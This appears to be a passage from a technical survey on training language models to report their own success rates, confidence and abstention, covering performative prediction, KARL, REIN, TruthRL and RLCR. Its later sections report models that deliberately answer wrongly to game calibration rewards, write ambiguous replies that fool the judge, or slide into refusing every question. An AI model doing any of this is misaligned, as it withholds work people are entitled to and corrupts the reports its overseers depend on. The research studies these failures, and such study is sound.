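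The argument fails for reports that can only be yes or no. Suppose someone asks a model, "Will you answer no to this?" If it answers yes, it has not answered no, so the answer is false. If it answers no, it has done what it denied, so that answer is false too. Relabeling therefore can't produce a true answer. Reporting a probability avoids this problem, because a model that answered no at random half the time could truthfully report, when asked separately, that it does so 50 percent of the time.

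Probabilities have the same problem if a cutoff turns them into yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a system gives a model very little time for problems the model expects to solve and plenty of time for the rest. The model runs out of time and fails whenever it reports a chance of success above 50 percent, and it succeeds otherwise. Its true success rate is then always 0 or 1, the opposite of what the report suggests. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses an example with the same mathematics, in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The paper also mentions a real cutoff of this kind in Wisconsin, where the chance of graduating jumps for students whose predicted chance is low enough for schools to intervene.

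This matters for self-knowledge training because many of its labels depend on cutoffs, such as labeling a question "can answer" if the model gets it right in at least three of five attempts. Under its assumptions, the continuity argument guarantees that a self-consistent set of reported success rates exists, but it does not guarantee the same for "solve" and "delegate" labels.

### Retraining toward a stable point

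Even if a self-consistent report exists, relabeling may not find it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies when repeated retraining reaches a self-consistent result. Prediction is performative when a model's predictions change the data it is later judged on. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the new defaults, its predictions change, and the defaults change again.

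They developed the theory for predictions about people and institutions. Applying it to a model's reports about itself is an analogy in which the model's own behavior takes the place of the borrowers'. In their notation, θ stands for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the data that results from using that model, and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss, or error, on a piece of data z. One round of retraining is:

θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₖ)

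A stable point is a model θ* that this step leaves unchanged. It has the lowest possible loss on the data it produces. For self-reports, a stable point would be a model that stays the same when a developer retrains it on labels measured on that same model.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if the data responds weakly enough to changes in the model. The condition involves three numbers:

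- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the parameters move by one unit.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters change. A high value means that the loss rises steeply on either side of its lowest point, which holds the best parameters firmly in place.
- Smoothness, β, limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss.

Retraining converges if sensitivity is less than strong convexity divided by smoothness:

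ε < γ / β

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, each round removes at least half of the remaining distance.

### A worked example

Suppose a model reports only its success rate, r, and its loss is half the squared difference between r and the measured rate. The strong convexity and smoothness constants of this loss both equal 1, so the condition becomes ε < 1. The sensitivity ε is the steepness of R, or how much the true success rate changes per unit change in the report.

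First let R(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r, so that reporting a higher success rate slightly raises the real one. Training on "20 percent" produces a model that succeeds 40 percent of the time, and training on "40 percent" then produces one that succeeds 50 percent of the time. The sensitivity is 0.5, so the gap between the report and its stable value of 0.6 halves each round. Starting from 0.2, the report comes within one percentage point of 0.6 after six rounds.

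Now let R(r) = 1.1 − 1.2r, so reporting a higher success rate lowers the real one. This might happen if a model that expects to succeed checks its work less. The report 0.5 is still self-consistent, since 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5, but the sensitivity is 1.2, so the condition fails. Any error changes sign and grows by 20% in each round.

| Round | Report if R(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r | Report if R(r) = 1.1 − 1.2r |
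|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.560 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.428 |
| 3 | 0.550 | 0.586 |
| 4 | 0.575 | 0.396 |

A success rate can't go below 0 or above 1, so the swings in the last column eventually hit those limits. The report reaches 1 by round 13 and then alternates between 1 and 0, so the developer would get the worst possible reports despite relabeling conscientiously.

Keeping the old labels helps in this second case. If the developer trains each round on the average of all the measurements so far, the reports go 0.45, 0.56, 0.494, 0.498 and settle at 0.5, because each new measurement moves the average less than the one before.

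### The most accurate model may not be stable

A stable point is not necessarily the model with the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends on the prediction. In one version, the chance of heads is 0.7 plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 0.5. The stable prediction is 0.75, and the coin then comes up heads 75 percent of the time. But a prediction of 0.83 has a lower average squared error, even though the coin comes up heads only 77 percent of the time. The higher prediction makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

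For self-reports, the stable point is closer to what a developer wants, because the reports there match the model. Aiming for the lowest loss instead could reward a model for making its behavior easier to predict.

### Why the guarantee doesn't cover language models

A strongly convex loss has a single best setting of the parameters. A neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its parameters, and Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their assumptions is missing. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly avoids this problem by requiring the loss to be convex in the model's predictions rather than in its parameters, and by defining sensitivity differently. Squared error on a reported probability meets the convexity requirement. The response to the predictions would still have to be weak enough for retraining to converge, and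 researchers do not seem to have measured this for self-reports.

The analogy is also weak because the worked example treats the success rate as a function of the report, while a language model's behavior depends on all its parameters. Two models could give identical reports and succeed at different rates. Restarting from M0 in each round reduces this problem, because then the labels are the main difference between rounds.

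A developer could roughly estimate the sensitivity by training several copies of M0 on labels shifted up or down by known amounts. If raising the reported success rates by 10 points raised the real ones by 5, the sensitivity would be about 0.5 and relabeling would probably settle. This would take as much compute as several rounds of the loop, but the developer would also learn whether those rounds were worth running.

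When the response is too strong, a stable point can be very hard to find even if it exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that when εβ/γ is just above 1, finding an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete. That makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known fast method. This is true even with a squared loss and data that responds linearly, as in the worked example. The difficulty comes from having many reports that affect one another, since with one report the answer takes a line of algebra. The paper also proves that any method that explores the problem only by retraining can need exponentially many rounds. Both results are for the worst case, and language models may be much easier.

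A penalty that keeps the parameters near a fixed value can increase the curvature γ enough to satisfy the condition, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that it can also eliminate the meaningful stable points. In the worked example, where R(r) = 1.1 − 1.2r, adding a penalty of 0.25r² pulls the report toward zero. The curvature rises to 1.5 and εβ/γ falls to 0.8. The loop then converges and the labels stop changing, but the report settles at 0.41 while the model succeeds 61 percent of the time.

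### Mixtures of models

Farina and Perdomo avoid most of these obstacles by looking for a stable mixture instead of a single stable model. A mixture is a set of models from which the developer picks one at random for each use. It is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss than the mixture on the data the mixture produces.

They show that any no-regret learning method yields such a mixture, no matter how the data responds to the predictions. A method has no regret if, over many rounds, its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. To form the mixture, the developer saves the model from every round and chooses among them with equal probability. With squared loss, the remaining instability shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of rounds. One suitable method is to train in each round on the data from all rounds so far, like the averaging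 that settled the second worked example.

In the cutoff example, where retraining on only the newest label alternates between 0 and 1, this method gives reports of 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57 and so on. The reports approach 0.5 and about half of the models succeed, so the mixture as a whole is roughly accurate. But each model in it is badly wrong about itself, because those that report exactly 0.5 always succeed and those that report slightly more always fail. Developers usually release one model and want to know about that one, so the guarantee is weaker for them than for a bank that cares about its average error across many borrowers.

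### Stable reports from a useless model

A model that refuses every request and reports that it will refuse is accurate about itself. Measuring it again gives the same labels, and retraining on them changes nothing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces is always consistent with it, even when a much better model exists.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that there can also be several stable points. The loop may end at a bad one. Suppose R(r) = 1.5r − 0.25, limited to the range from 0 to 1, so that confidence strongly improves performance. The reports 0, 0.5 and 1 are all self-consistent. A loop that starts at 0.6 climbs to 1, while one that starts at 0.4 falls to 0 and produces a model that correctly reports that it always fails. Keeping the old labels slows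 this fall but doesn't prevent it.

Kehrenberg and colleagues note that stability is much easier to check than optimality. A developer can check stability by relabeling the current model and seeing whether retraining would change anything. Showing that a model is the best available would require comparing it with every alternative, each on the data that it would produce. The developer therefore can't tell from a settled loop whether the model is any good, and also has to track how many questions it answers correctly.

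Abstention training is especially prone to drift toward refusal, because a model that says "I don't know" gives no correct answer to count in the next round of measurement. If the developer counts every refusal as a failure, the question keeps its "I don't know" label even if the model has since learned the answer. Any known fact that the model forgets gets the same label. If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and loses 5 percent of its remaining correct answers each round, with none coming back, it would answer only about 36 correctly after ten rounds.

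To avoid this, the developer has to measure what the model would say if it didn't decline, for example by using a prompt that requires an answer. The developer could instead measure a copy trained without refusals, as Zhu and colleagues did to detect dynamic conflict. Both methods are imperfect, because a model trained to decline may answer less well when forced to, and a separately trained copy may not know the same things.

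## Labels measured on the current model during reinforcement learning

When the developer relabels in rounds, the labels fall a whole round of training behind the model. Reinforcement learning can cut that delay to a single update, because the model already answers the training questions at every step, and the developer can use those answers to measure the model as well as to train it.

### How group sampling gives a fresh label

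Most of this work uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, one training step works as follows:

1. The current model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result is the answer's advantage.
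4. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

The advantage is:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Some older methods train a second network to estimate the expected reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so developers often run it with far more samples per question.

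The developer can use the same group of answers to estimate how often the current model gets the question right, without generating any more. If two of eight answers are right, the estimated success rate is 25 percent. Gao and colleagues trained on 19,200 questions with groups of eight, so the training itself required 153,600 answers.

The answers come from the model just before the update, so the label is about one update old when training uses it. The delay between labeling a question and the end of training can be much longer, and is easier to overlook. Gao and colleagues went through their questions once, in batches of 64 to 256, for a total of 75 to 300 updates. A question in the first batch gets its label from a model that has barely changed, and they don't measure that label again. The finished model will report accurately on that question only if what it learned from later questions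 carries over.

### How KARL uses the group

Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, treats a question as within the model's knowledge if at least one of the eight answers is right. That test determines the reward for abstaining. The table compares KARL's reward with a plain reward for right answers and TruthRL's fixed reward, neither of which depends on the test.

| Reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
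|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| TruthRL | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| KARL, at least one right answer in the group | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| KARL, no right answer in the group | – | +1 | −1 |

Gao and colleagues first use a text search to pick out the abstentions, then have a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, compare the remaining answers with the reference answer. When they had the larger model do both jobs, the model in training learned to write ambiguous replies that could pass as correct if they happened to contain the answer and as uncertain if they didn't.

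KARL's training has two stages of equal length. In the first, half of the questions use the plain reward and half use KARL's own reward. In the second, all questions use KARL's reward. The first stage includes the plain reward to avoid what Gao and colleagues call the abstention trap.

### The abstention trap

In a group with seven wrong answers and one "I don't know", the average under TruthRL's fixed reward is −0.875. The abstention earns 0, which is above average, so it becomes more likely. When Gao and colleagues sampled answers from two models before training, most of the groups that affect abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Early training therefore mostly teaches the model to abstain, before it has had a chance to find the right answers.

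The model can end up abstaining on every question. Once all eight samples are abstentions, they have the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model stops learning. With batches of 64 questions, Llama-3.1-8B quickly reached 100 percent abstention under the fixed reward.

Fresh labels don't prevent this. In the example, KARL's reward is +1 for the abstention and −1 for each wrong answer, a gap twice as large as TruthRL's. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is also twice as large, so the abstention has an advantage of about 2.6 under both rewards. The plain reward prevents it because wrong answers and abstentions both get 0, so the model learns nothing from the group.

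Too much of the plain reward causes the opposite problem. When Gao and colleagues used it for every question in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining entirely. The second stage could not undo this because the samples contained no abstentions to reward.

### How much the fresh labels contribute

Gao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions after several kinds of training, including R-Tuning, the supervised method that labels questions using the original model. The figures are percentages of all questions.

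| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to admit ignorance | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 | 56.8 | 18.4 |
| Plain reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| TruthRL | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL's reward throughout | 36.0 | 50.0 | 14.0 |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

KARL clearly improved on R-Tuning, giving more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones, but R-Tuning differs in being supervised as well as in using old labels. In the closer comparison, with TruthRL, KARL gave 7.8 points more right answers and 5.2 points more wrong ones. On the questions each answered, KARL was right 72 percent of the time and TruthRL 75 percent, so KARL's advantage is that it answers more often.

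Most of that advantage comes from the first stage. Training with KARL's reward throughout, which uses fresh labels but no plain reward, gave results close to TruthRL's, with 1.1 points more right answers and 2.5 points more wrong ones.

The way GRPO computes advantages helps explain why the difference is so small. Once GRPO divides by the standard deviation, KARL's reward and TruthRL's produce the same advantages in any group that contains only two of the three outcomes (right answer, wrong answer and abstention). They differ only in groups that contain all three. Take a group with one right answer, three abstentions and four wrong answers. TruthRL's average reward is −0.375, so abstaining is above average and the update makes it more likely. KARL's average is −0.75 and abstaining earns −1, so the update makes it less likely.

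In such mixed groups, TruthRL's reward encourages abstention whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. Its reward values are fixed, but their effect depends on what the current model can do. Comparing KARL with TruthRL therefore mostly compares two rules for when a model should answer, rather than fresh labels with stale ones. KARL's rule is more permissive because it requires only one right answer in eight.

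*TruthRL* tests this more directly in a variant that adds labels measured on the original model before training. If none of the original model's 256 answers to a question had been right, the reward became +1 for abstaining and −1 for anything else, including a right answer. Other questions kept the fixed reward. This lowered the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones from 25.6 to 23.2, averaged over four sets of questions with relevant documents supplied.

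The paper attributes the drop to labels that became outdated as the model changed. The rewards support this explanation more strongly than the paper notes. On a question labeled unknown, the old label has no effect after GRPO's rescaling unless the group contains a correct answer. The old labels therefore affected training only where the current model contradicted them, and there they penalized correct answers. Some of these contradictions could be luck, since a model with a very low success rate can answer incorrectly 256 times in a row. The 2.4-point gap could also come partly from variation between training runs.

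Old labels were still much better than no labels. Adding them to a reward that treated abstentions like wrong answers raised the same score from 4.5 to 11.7.

Fresh labels should matter more when training changes the model more. The plain reward raised right answers from 38.7 to 56.3 percent, and at most 6 points of that can come from the model no longer abstaining. If the labels had recorded whether the original model's single answer was right, many would have gone stale. KARL's labels are less likely to go stale, because a question that the model already answered correctly once in eight attempts doesn't change category when the model becomes reliable at it. Gao and colleagues would have had to rerun both stages with labels fixed on the original model to find out how much freshness contributes. Their ablations vary the reward mix, timing, group size and question difficulty, but not the age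 of the labels.

### Noise from small groups

A group of eight attempts is a small sample. If the model gets a question right 10 percent of the time, all eight attempts will fail with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. When that happens, KARL rewards the model for abstaining, but the other 57 percent of the time it penalizes abstaining on the same question. The table gives the chance of no right answer for other success rates and group sizes.

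| True success rate | 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

With groups of four, KARL's correct answers on Natural Questions fell from 42.7 to 32.2 percent and its abstentions rose from 40.6 to 56.8 percent. Groups of 16 did no better than groups of eight.

*REIN*, which uses the same test with groups of 16, calculates how high the true success rate could still be when every attempt in a group fails. At 95 percent confidence, the upper limit is 31 percent after eight failures, 17 percent after 16, and just under 5 percent after 64.

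The group size also changes the success rate at which a question is equally likely to get either label. That rate is 8.3 percent with eight samples and 4.2 percent with 16, so a developer who doubles the group size to reduce noise also teaches the model to attempt harder questions.

A noisy fresh label can still be better than a precise old one, and fresh labels are most reliable where the model has changed most. Suppose training raises the success rate on a question from zero to 10 percent. The old label will always be "unknown", while the fresh one will be "unknown" 43 percent of the time. If the success rate rises to 50 percent, the fresh label will almost never be "unknown".

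Abstentions make the sample even smaller. Suppose a model would get a question right half the time but abstains in six of eight samples. Both attempts will fail 25 percent of the time, whereas eight attempts would all fail only 0.4 percent of the time. When both fail, training rewards the six abstentions, which makes attempts rarer. Repeated relabeling has the same weakness when it counts refusals as failures, but here the problem occurs within a single group.

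### Labels for a draft answer

REIN also collects information that could reduce this problem. The model writes out its reasoning, which usually leads to a draft answer, then judges whether the draft is reliable, and finally answers or says "I don't know". The model earns +1 if its judgment matches the draft's correctness and −1 if it doesn't. The training program can therefore check what the model would have answered even when it abstains.

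Across four benchmarks, the trained Qwen2.5-7B abstained or gave an unreadable final answer 262 times, 33 of them after a correct draft. REIN's group test counts only final answers. Counting correct drafts as well would give a better estimate of what the model can do and would take little extra work.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, REIN's abstention reward cut wrong answers from 15.2 to 9.2 percent of problems compared with GRPO without that reward, while right answers fell only from 84.6 to 84.3 percent. The model could already solve most of these problems, so all-wrong groups were probably rare and the abstention trap weaker than on Natural Questions. Without either of REIN's two rewards, the model judged 28 percent of its wrong drafts reliable. The reward for judging drafts reduced this to 19 percent, and the two rewards together reduced it to 11 percent.

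*REIN* also compares its method with TruthRL on Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over four benchmarks, both models answered about 90 percent of questions, and REIN's answers were right 4.7 points more often. Both methods learn from the current model's samples, so the comparison is evidence about judging drafts more than about using labels measured on the current model.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining works less well for long responses, which can be partly right and partly wrong. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) instead divides each response into individual facts. The current model checks each fact against outside sources, and the training rewards or penalizes the words involved.

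### Training stated confidence

Asking the model for a probability avoids having to choose a cutoff. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to reason about a question, answer it and state their confidence in the answer. Their method, RLCR, uses this reward:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. At a confidence of 0.9, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one.

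Suppose the model's answers to some type of question are right with probability p. Its average reward is:

p − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²] = p² − (c − p)²

For any fixed p, this is highest when c = p, so the model does best by reporting its actual success rate. Because of the p² term, the model also gets more reward when it is right more often. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) confirms that this reward gives a model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose, whereas a reward for confidence alone can.

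The report that earns the highest average reward changes with the model's success rate. A model that is right 40 percent of the time does best to report 0.4. If training raises its success rate to 70 percent, reporting 0.4 earns an average reward of 0.40, while reporting 0.7 earns 0.49. The current model's right and wrong answers set the target, so the developer doesn't have to measure the success rate or replace any labels.

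A single z is a very noisy measure of p, but it is right on average, so the group size doesn't shift the target as it does in KARL. p does depend on which answers the model can tell apart. If the model can't distinguish its good answers from its bad ones, it gets the most reward by giving them all the same average confidence.

Damani and colleagues found that RLCR substantially improved calibration and kept accuracy high, both on the kinds of question used in training and on other kinds. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers, made calibration worse. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran RLCR again on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They trained it on mathematics and tested it on eight sets each of mathematics problems and general questions. Calibration error in the table is the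 average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Math accuracy | Math calibration error | General accuracy | General calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 34.4 | 45.4 | 46.9 |
| Reward for right answers only | 64.2 | 31.5 | 43.9 | 51.5 |
| RLCR | 65.3 | 14.5 | 44.0 | 31.2 |
| Supervised confidence training only | 58.5 | 14.2 | 46.4 | 25.5 |
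| Supervised training, then RLCR | 67.2 | 8.6 | 45.7 | 18.2 |

RLCR more than halved the calibration error on mathematics and matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning. Rewarding only correct answers worsened calibration on general questions, as Damani and colleagues had found, but slightly improved it on mathematics. The model was initially overconfident, so becoming more accurate would reduce its calibration error even if its stated confidence stayed the same.

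On general questions, the error after RLCR was still 31 points. The reward keeps confidence in line with the current model only on the kinds of question in the training data. On other kinds, the model has to generalize, and its confidence can be far off even though every label was measured on the current model.

### Confidence values the model never tries

Wang and colleagues also identified a limit on this kind of training. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces, so if a model never outputs a confidence of 0.3, it can't learn that 0.3 would have received a higher reward. Before training, the three models they examined gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 percent of their responses, and they were confident even when wrong.

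They show this by treating each possible confidence value as a choice with a probability. The push that training gives to a value is:

push = probability of choosing the value × (its average reward − the average reward overall)

Suppose a model is right 30 percent of the time on some type of question, but reports 0.95 in 99 percent of cases and 0.3 in the other 1 percent. Reporting 0.3 gets 0.42 more reward on average, but the push toward it is only about 0.004. The push would be 25 times larger if the model chose the two values equally often. A group of eight answers has a 92 percent chance of containing no report of 0.3.

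When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the model mostly shifted between a few high confidence values. It was 39.1 percent less accurate on the MinervaMath mathematics problems than on the easier Math500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 percent lower. They also report that its ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones didn't improve during training. This seems to conflict with their final tests, in which the trained model was clearly better at this than the untrained one, scoring 82 compared with 72 on mathematics (guessing would score 50). The limit therefore slows learning but doesn't stop it.

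To address this, they add supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They draw 50 answers to each question from the original model and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model gets a question right 60 percent of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3. They then train on equal numbers of answers for each target value, so the training covers the whole range of confidence. The model learns confidence from all the answers but reasoning only from the right ones.

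These labels describe the original model and are out of date by the end of training. They are still useful, because they only have to get the model to use low values as well as high ones. RLCR can then correct those values against the current model. The combination lowered the calibration error on mathematics from 14.5 to 8.6 points, and the supervised stage also improved the calibration of four other reinforcement learning methods. On its own, the supervised stage matched RLCR's calibration error on mathematics, but it made the model worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on general questions.

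Abstention training has the same limit, which caused a version of KARL with only the plain reward in its first stage to fail. REIN addresses this by offering "I don't know" as an option in the prompt early in training, so that abstentions appear among the samples and training can reward them. Later prompts omit this reminder.

### Agents that predict their own failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B as an agent on long tasks to state, at every step, its confidence that the current attempt would succeed. The agent made six attempts at each task, and the final result of each attempt became the label for all of its steps. GRPO already requires those attempts, so the labels again require no extra computation.

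Hathidara rewarded the agent's confidence c with 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the calibration error over all steps fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12, depending on the version of the reward. The agent's success rate stayed at about 20 percent.

Much of this improvement came from learning that failure is common. Only 5.7 percent of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts run longer. The agent's average confidence fell from 48 percent to between 8 and 16 percent. An agent that always reported 6 percent confidence would have had almost no calibration error.

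Part of the remaining error probably comes from the reward. Two versions included a small bonus, 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), to keep the confidence c away from 0 and 1. With this bonus added to the basic reward, the best report for an agent with chance of success p is (p + 0.2)/1.4 rather than p, so an agent with a 5.7 percent chance does best to report about 18 percent. Those two versions ended with errors of about 11 points, compared with about 5 for the two that instead rewarded differences from the group's average confidence.

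The agent learned more than the overall failure rate. Among the 10 percent of early steps where it was most confident, 56 to 66 percent belonged to successful attempts, compared with 49 percent before training. The gain came from recognizing which tasks it would fail. When it succeeded at a task on one attempt and failed on another, training didn't detectably improve its ability to tell the attempts apart. In a second environment, the text game TextWorld, it got better at this, though only in the first few steps.

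Hathidara also trained agents offline, on recorded attempts by the untrained model, and their confidence became much better at predicting the recorded outcomes. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the chance that a step from a successful attempt got higher confidence than one from a failed attempt rose from 46 to 85 percent. But the untrained agent produced those outcomes, so the test can't show whether the trained agent's confidence predicts the outcomes of its own attempts. In TextWorld, where the agent trained on its own live attempts, its success rate rose from 15 to 26 percent, so labels recorded before that training would have understated its success rate at the end.

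## When a model changes to fit its own reports

Measuring labels on the current model helps keep its reports accurate as its behavior changes. But its reports can also become accurate because its behavior changes to match them. Suppose a model reports that it solves 20 percent of some type of problem but actually solves 50 percent. Training could correct the report to 50 percent, or it could make the model fail more often until it solves only 20 percent.

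*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-description" for training that changes the report and "self-alignment" for training that changes the behavior. Both terms refer to deliberate training, but training meant only to improve the reports can also change the behavior.

### How shared weights link reports and behavior

The same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, produce both the report and the behavior. Let r be the reported success rate and b the real one, and suppose training penalizes the squared gap, (r − b)². If the training program takes into account that both depend on the weights, each step changes the weights by:

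2 × learning rate × (r − b) × (gradient of b − gradient of r)

When the reported rate r is higher than the actual rate b, this step lowers r and raises b. If r starts at 80 percent and b at 50 percent, and the two are equally easy to move and don't affect each other, they meet at 65 percent.

With labels from a file, b is a fixed number, so its gradient drops out of the formula. Training then no longer pushes the behavior toward the report, but it can still change the behavior, because the weights that control the report may also affect success. The size of the change depends on the overlap between the two gradients. If they overlap positively, the behavior moves in the same direction as the report, which can take it further from the report. For example, lowering the report from 80 to 50 percent also lowers the real success rate, so the label of 50 becomes too high.

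Reinforcement learning can also change a model to fit its own reports. If a model writes an answer and a confidence in one response, the reward usually applies to the whole response, so a reward meant for the confidence also changes how likely the model is to give each answer.

### What happens when only calibration is rewarded

RLCR combines a reward for right answers with a penalty for inaccurate confidence, −(c − z)², and its average reward is p² − (c − p)². (As before, c is the stated confidence, p is the chance of being right, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.) Suppose a developer keeps only the penalty. The reward for right answers adds p on average, so without it the average reward is:

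−p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The best report is still c = p, but it now earns −p(1 − p) instead of the combined reward's p².

| Chance of being right (p) | Calibration only: −p(1 − p) | Combined: p² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under the calibration reward alone, a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence earns the same reward as one that is always right and reports full confidence. Models often can't reliably answer hard questions correctly, but they can easily give wrong answers. So whenever a model's chance p of getting a question right is between 0 and 1, it earns more by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence than by trying.

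The calibration reward moves the model's behavior toward its report by scoring each answer. If the model states a confidence of 0.3, a right answer earns −0.49 and a wrong one earns −0.09, so training makes wrong answers more likely. Adding a reward of 1 for right answers raises the total for a right answer to 0.51 and leaves a wrong one at −0.09, so training then makes right answers more likely.

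Tan and colleagues observed this failure, which they call confidence reward hacking, when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics and reading questions. Accuracy was at most 0.03 percent at every level of difficulty when they used the calibration reward alone, compared with 21 to 95 percent when they rewarded only right answers. Models that hacked the reward sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

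Rewarding right answers does not stop a model from being wrong on purpose if calibration counts for too much. If the calibration term has weight k and the model would be right with probability p, its best average reward for trying is p − kp(1 − p). With k = 2 this equals p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model does better to be wrong on purpose on any question it would probably miss. The table shows percent accuracy on reading questions from which Tan and colleagues had removed some source passages.

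| Questions | Right answers only | Calibration weight 1 | Calibration weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.7 | 63.2 | 53.0 |
| Medium | 42.5 | 41.8 | 23.2 |
| Hard | 21.0 | 20.3 | 9.6 |

The losses at weight 2 are proportionally largest on the hard questions, as the formula suggests, but the formula doesn't predict the outcome reliably. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy even on easy questions was almost zero at weight 2, compared with 53 percent for the model trained only for right answers. On another set, accuracy on hard questions stayed at 32 percent. These figures are averages, so the 32 percent could come mostly from questions that the model reliably gets right.

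### What the derivation leaves out

The derivation treats each question separately, but the model uses the same weights for all of them, so improving on one question can make it worse at another. The combined reward can then favor predictability over accuracy. If the model has a 50 percent chance of answering each of two questions correctly, its average reward is 0.25. If the chances become 80 and 10 percent, the average reward rises to 0.325, although average accuracy falls from 50 to 45 percent.

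It also assumes that the model has already found the best report. In practice, the combined reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by 2c, where c is the stated confidence, so the difference is only 0.1 when the model reports a confidence of 0.05. Training therefore does little to improve a model that reports low confidence, unless the training method rescales the rewards.

A more basic problem with reports about tendencies is that there may be no right answer to reward. Suppose a model picks the more cautious of two options 60 percent of the time and reports this accurately. Its average calibration reward is −0.24, and it could raise that to zero by always or never picking the cautious option, if its reports changed to match. The developer needs another way to keep the model's behavior from changing, such as a penalty for departing from what it did before training.

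### Small networks that predict themselves

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, studied a similar effect in networks small enough to analyze. They trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, classify small photographs, or judge whether film reviews were positive. Some networks also had to predict their own hidden activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer. The training loss was:

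classification weight × classification error + self-prediction weight × average (predicted activation − actual activation)²

The network recomputed its activations for each input, so the target was never out of date. Training could adjust both the activations and the predictions, which is the case where r and b both move. A network with every activation at zero could predict its activations perfectly but couldn't classify anything, so the classification error penalizes that solution.

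The self-predicting networks became simpler by two measures. The weights in their final layer were more tightly clustered, and they had a lower real log canonical threshold, which is roughly the number of parameters a network effectively uses. This threshold generally fell further as the weight on self-prediction increased. Accuracy barely changed in most cases and rose slightly on film reviews. But the two smallest networks trained on digits failed to learn their main task properly when the weight on self-prediction was 20 or 50.

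These results fit the idea that a network can learn to predict itself partly by becoming easier to predict. However, the comparison networks had no second task, so adding any prediction task might have caused some of the simplification. Premakumar and colleagues also suggested that the simplified networks would be easier for other networks to predict, but didn't test this.

*Neural Network Quine* (Chang and Lipson, 2018) describes a more literal form of self-report, modeled on the quine, a computer program that prints its own source code. The network had 20,100 adjustable weights. Given the position of one weight, it had to output that weight's value.

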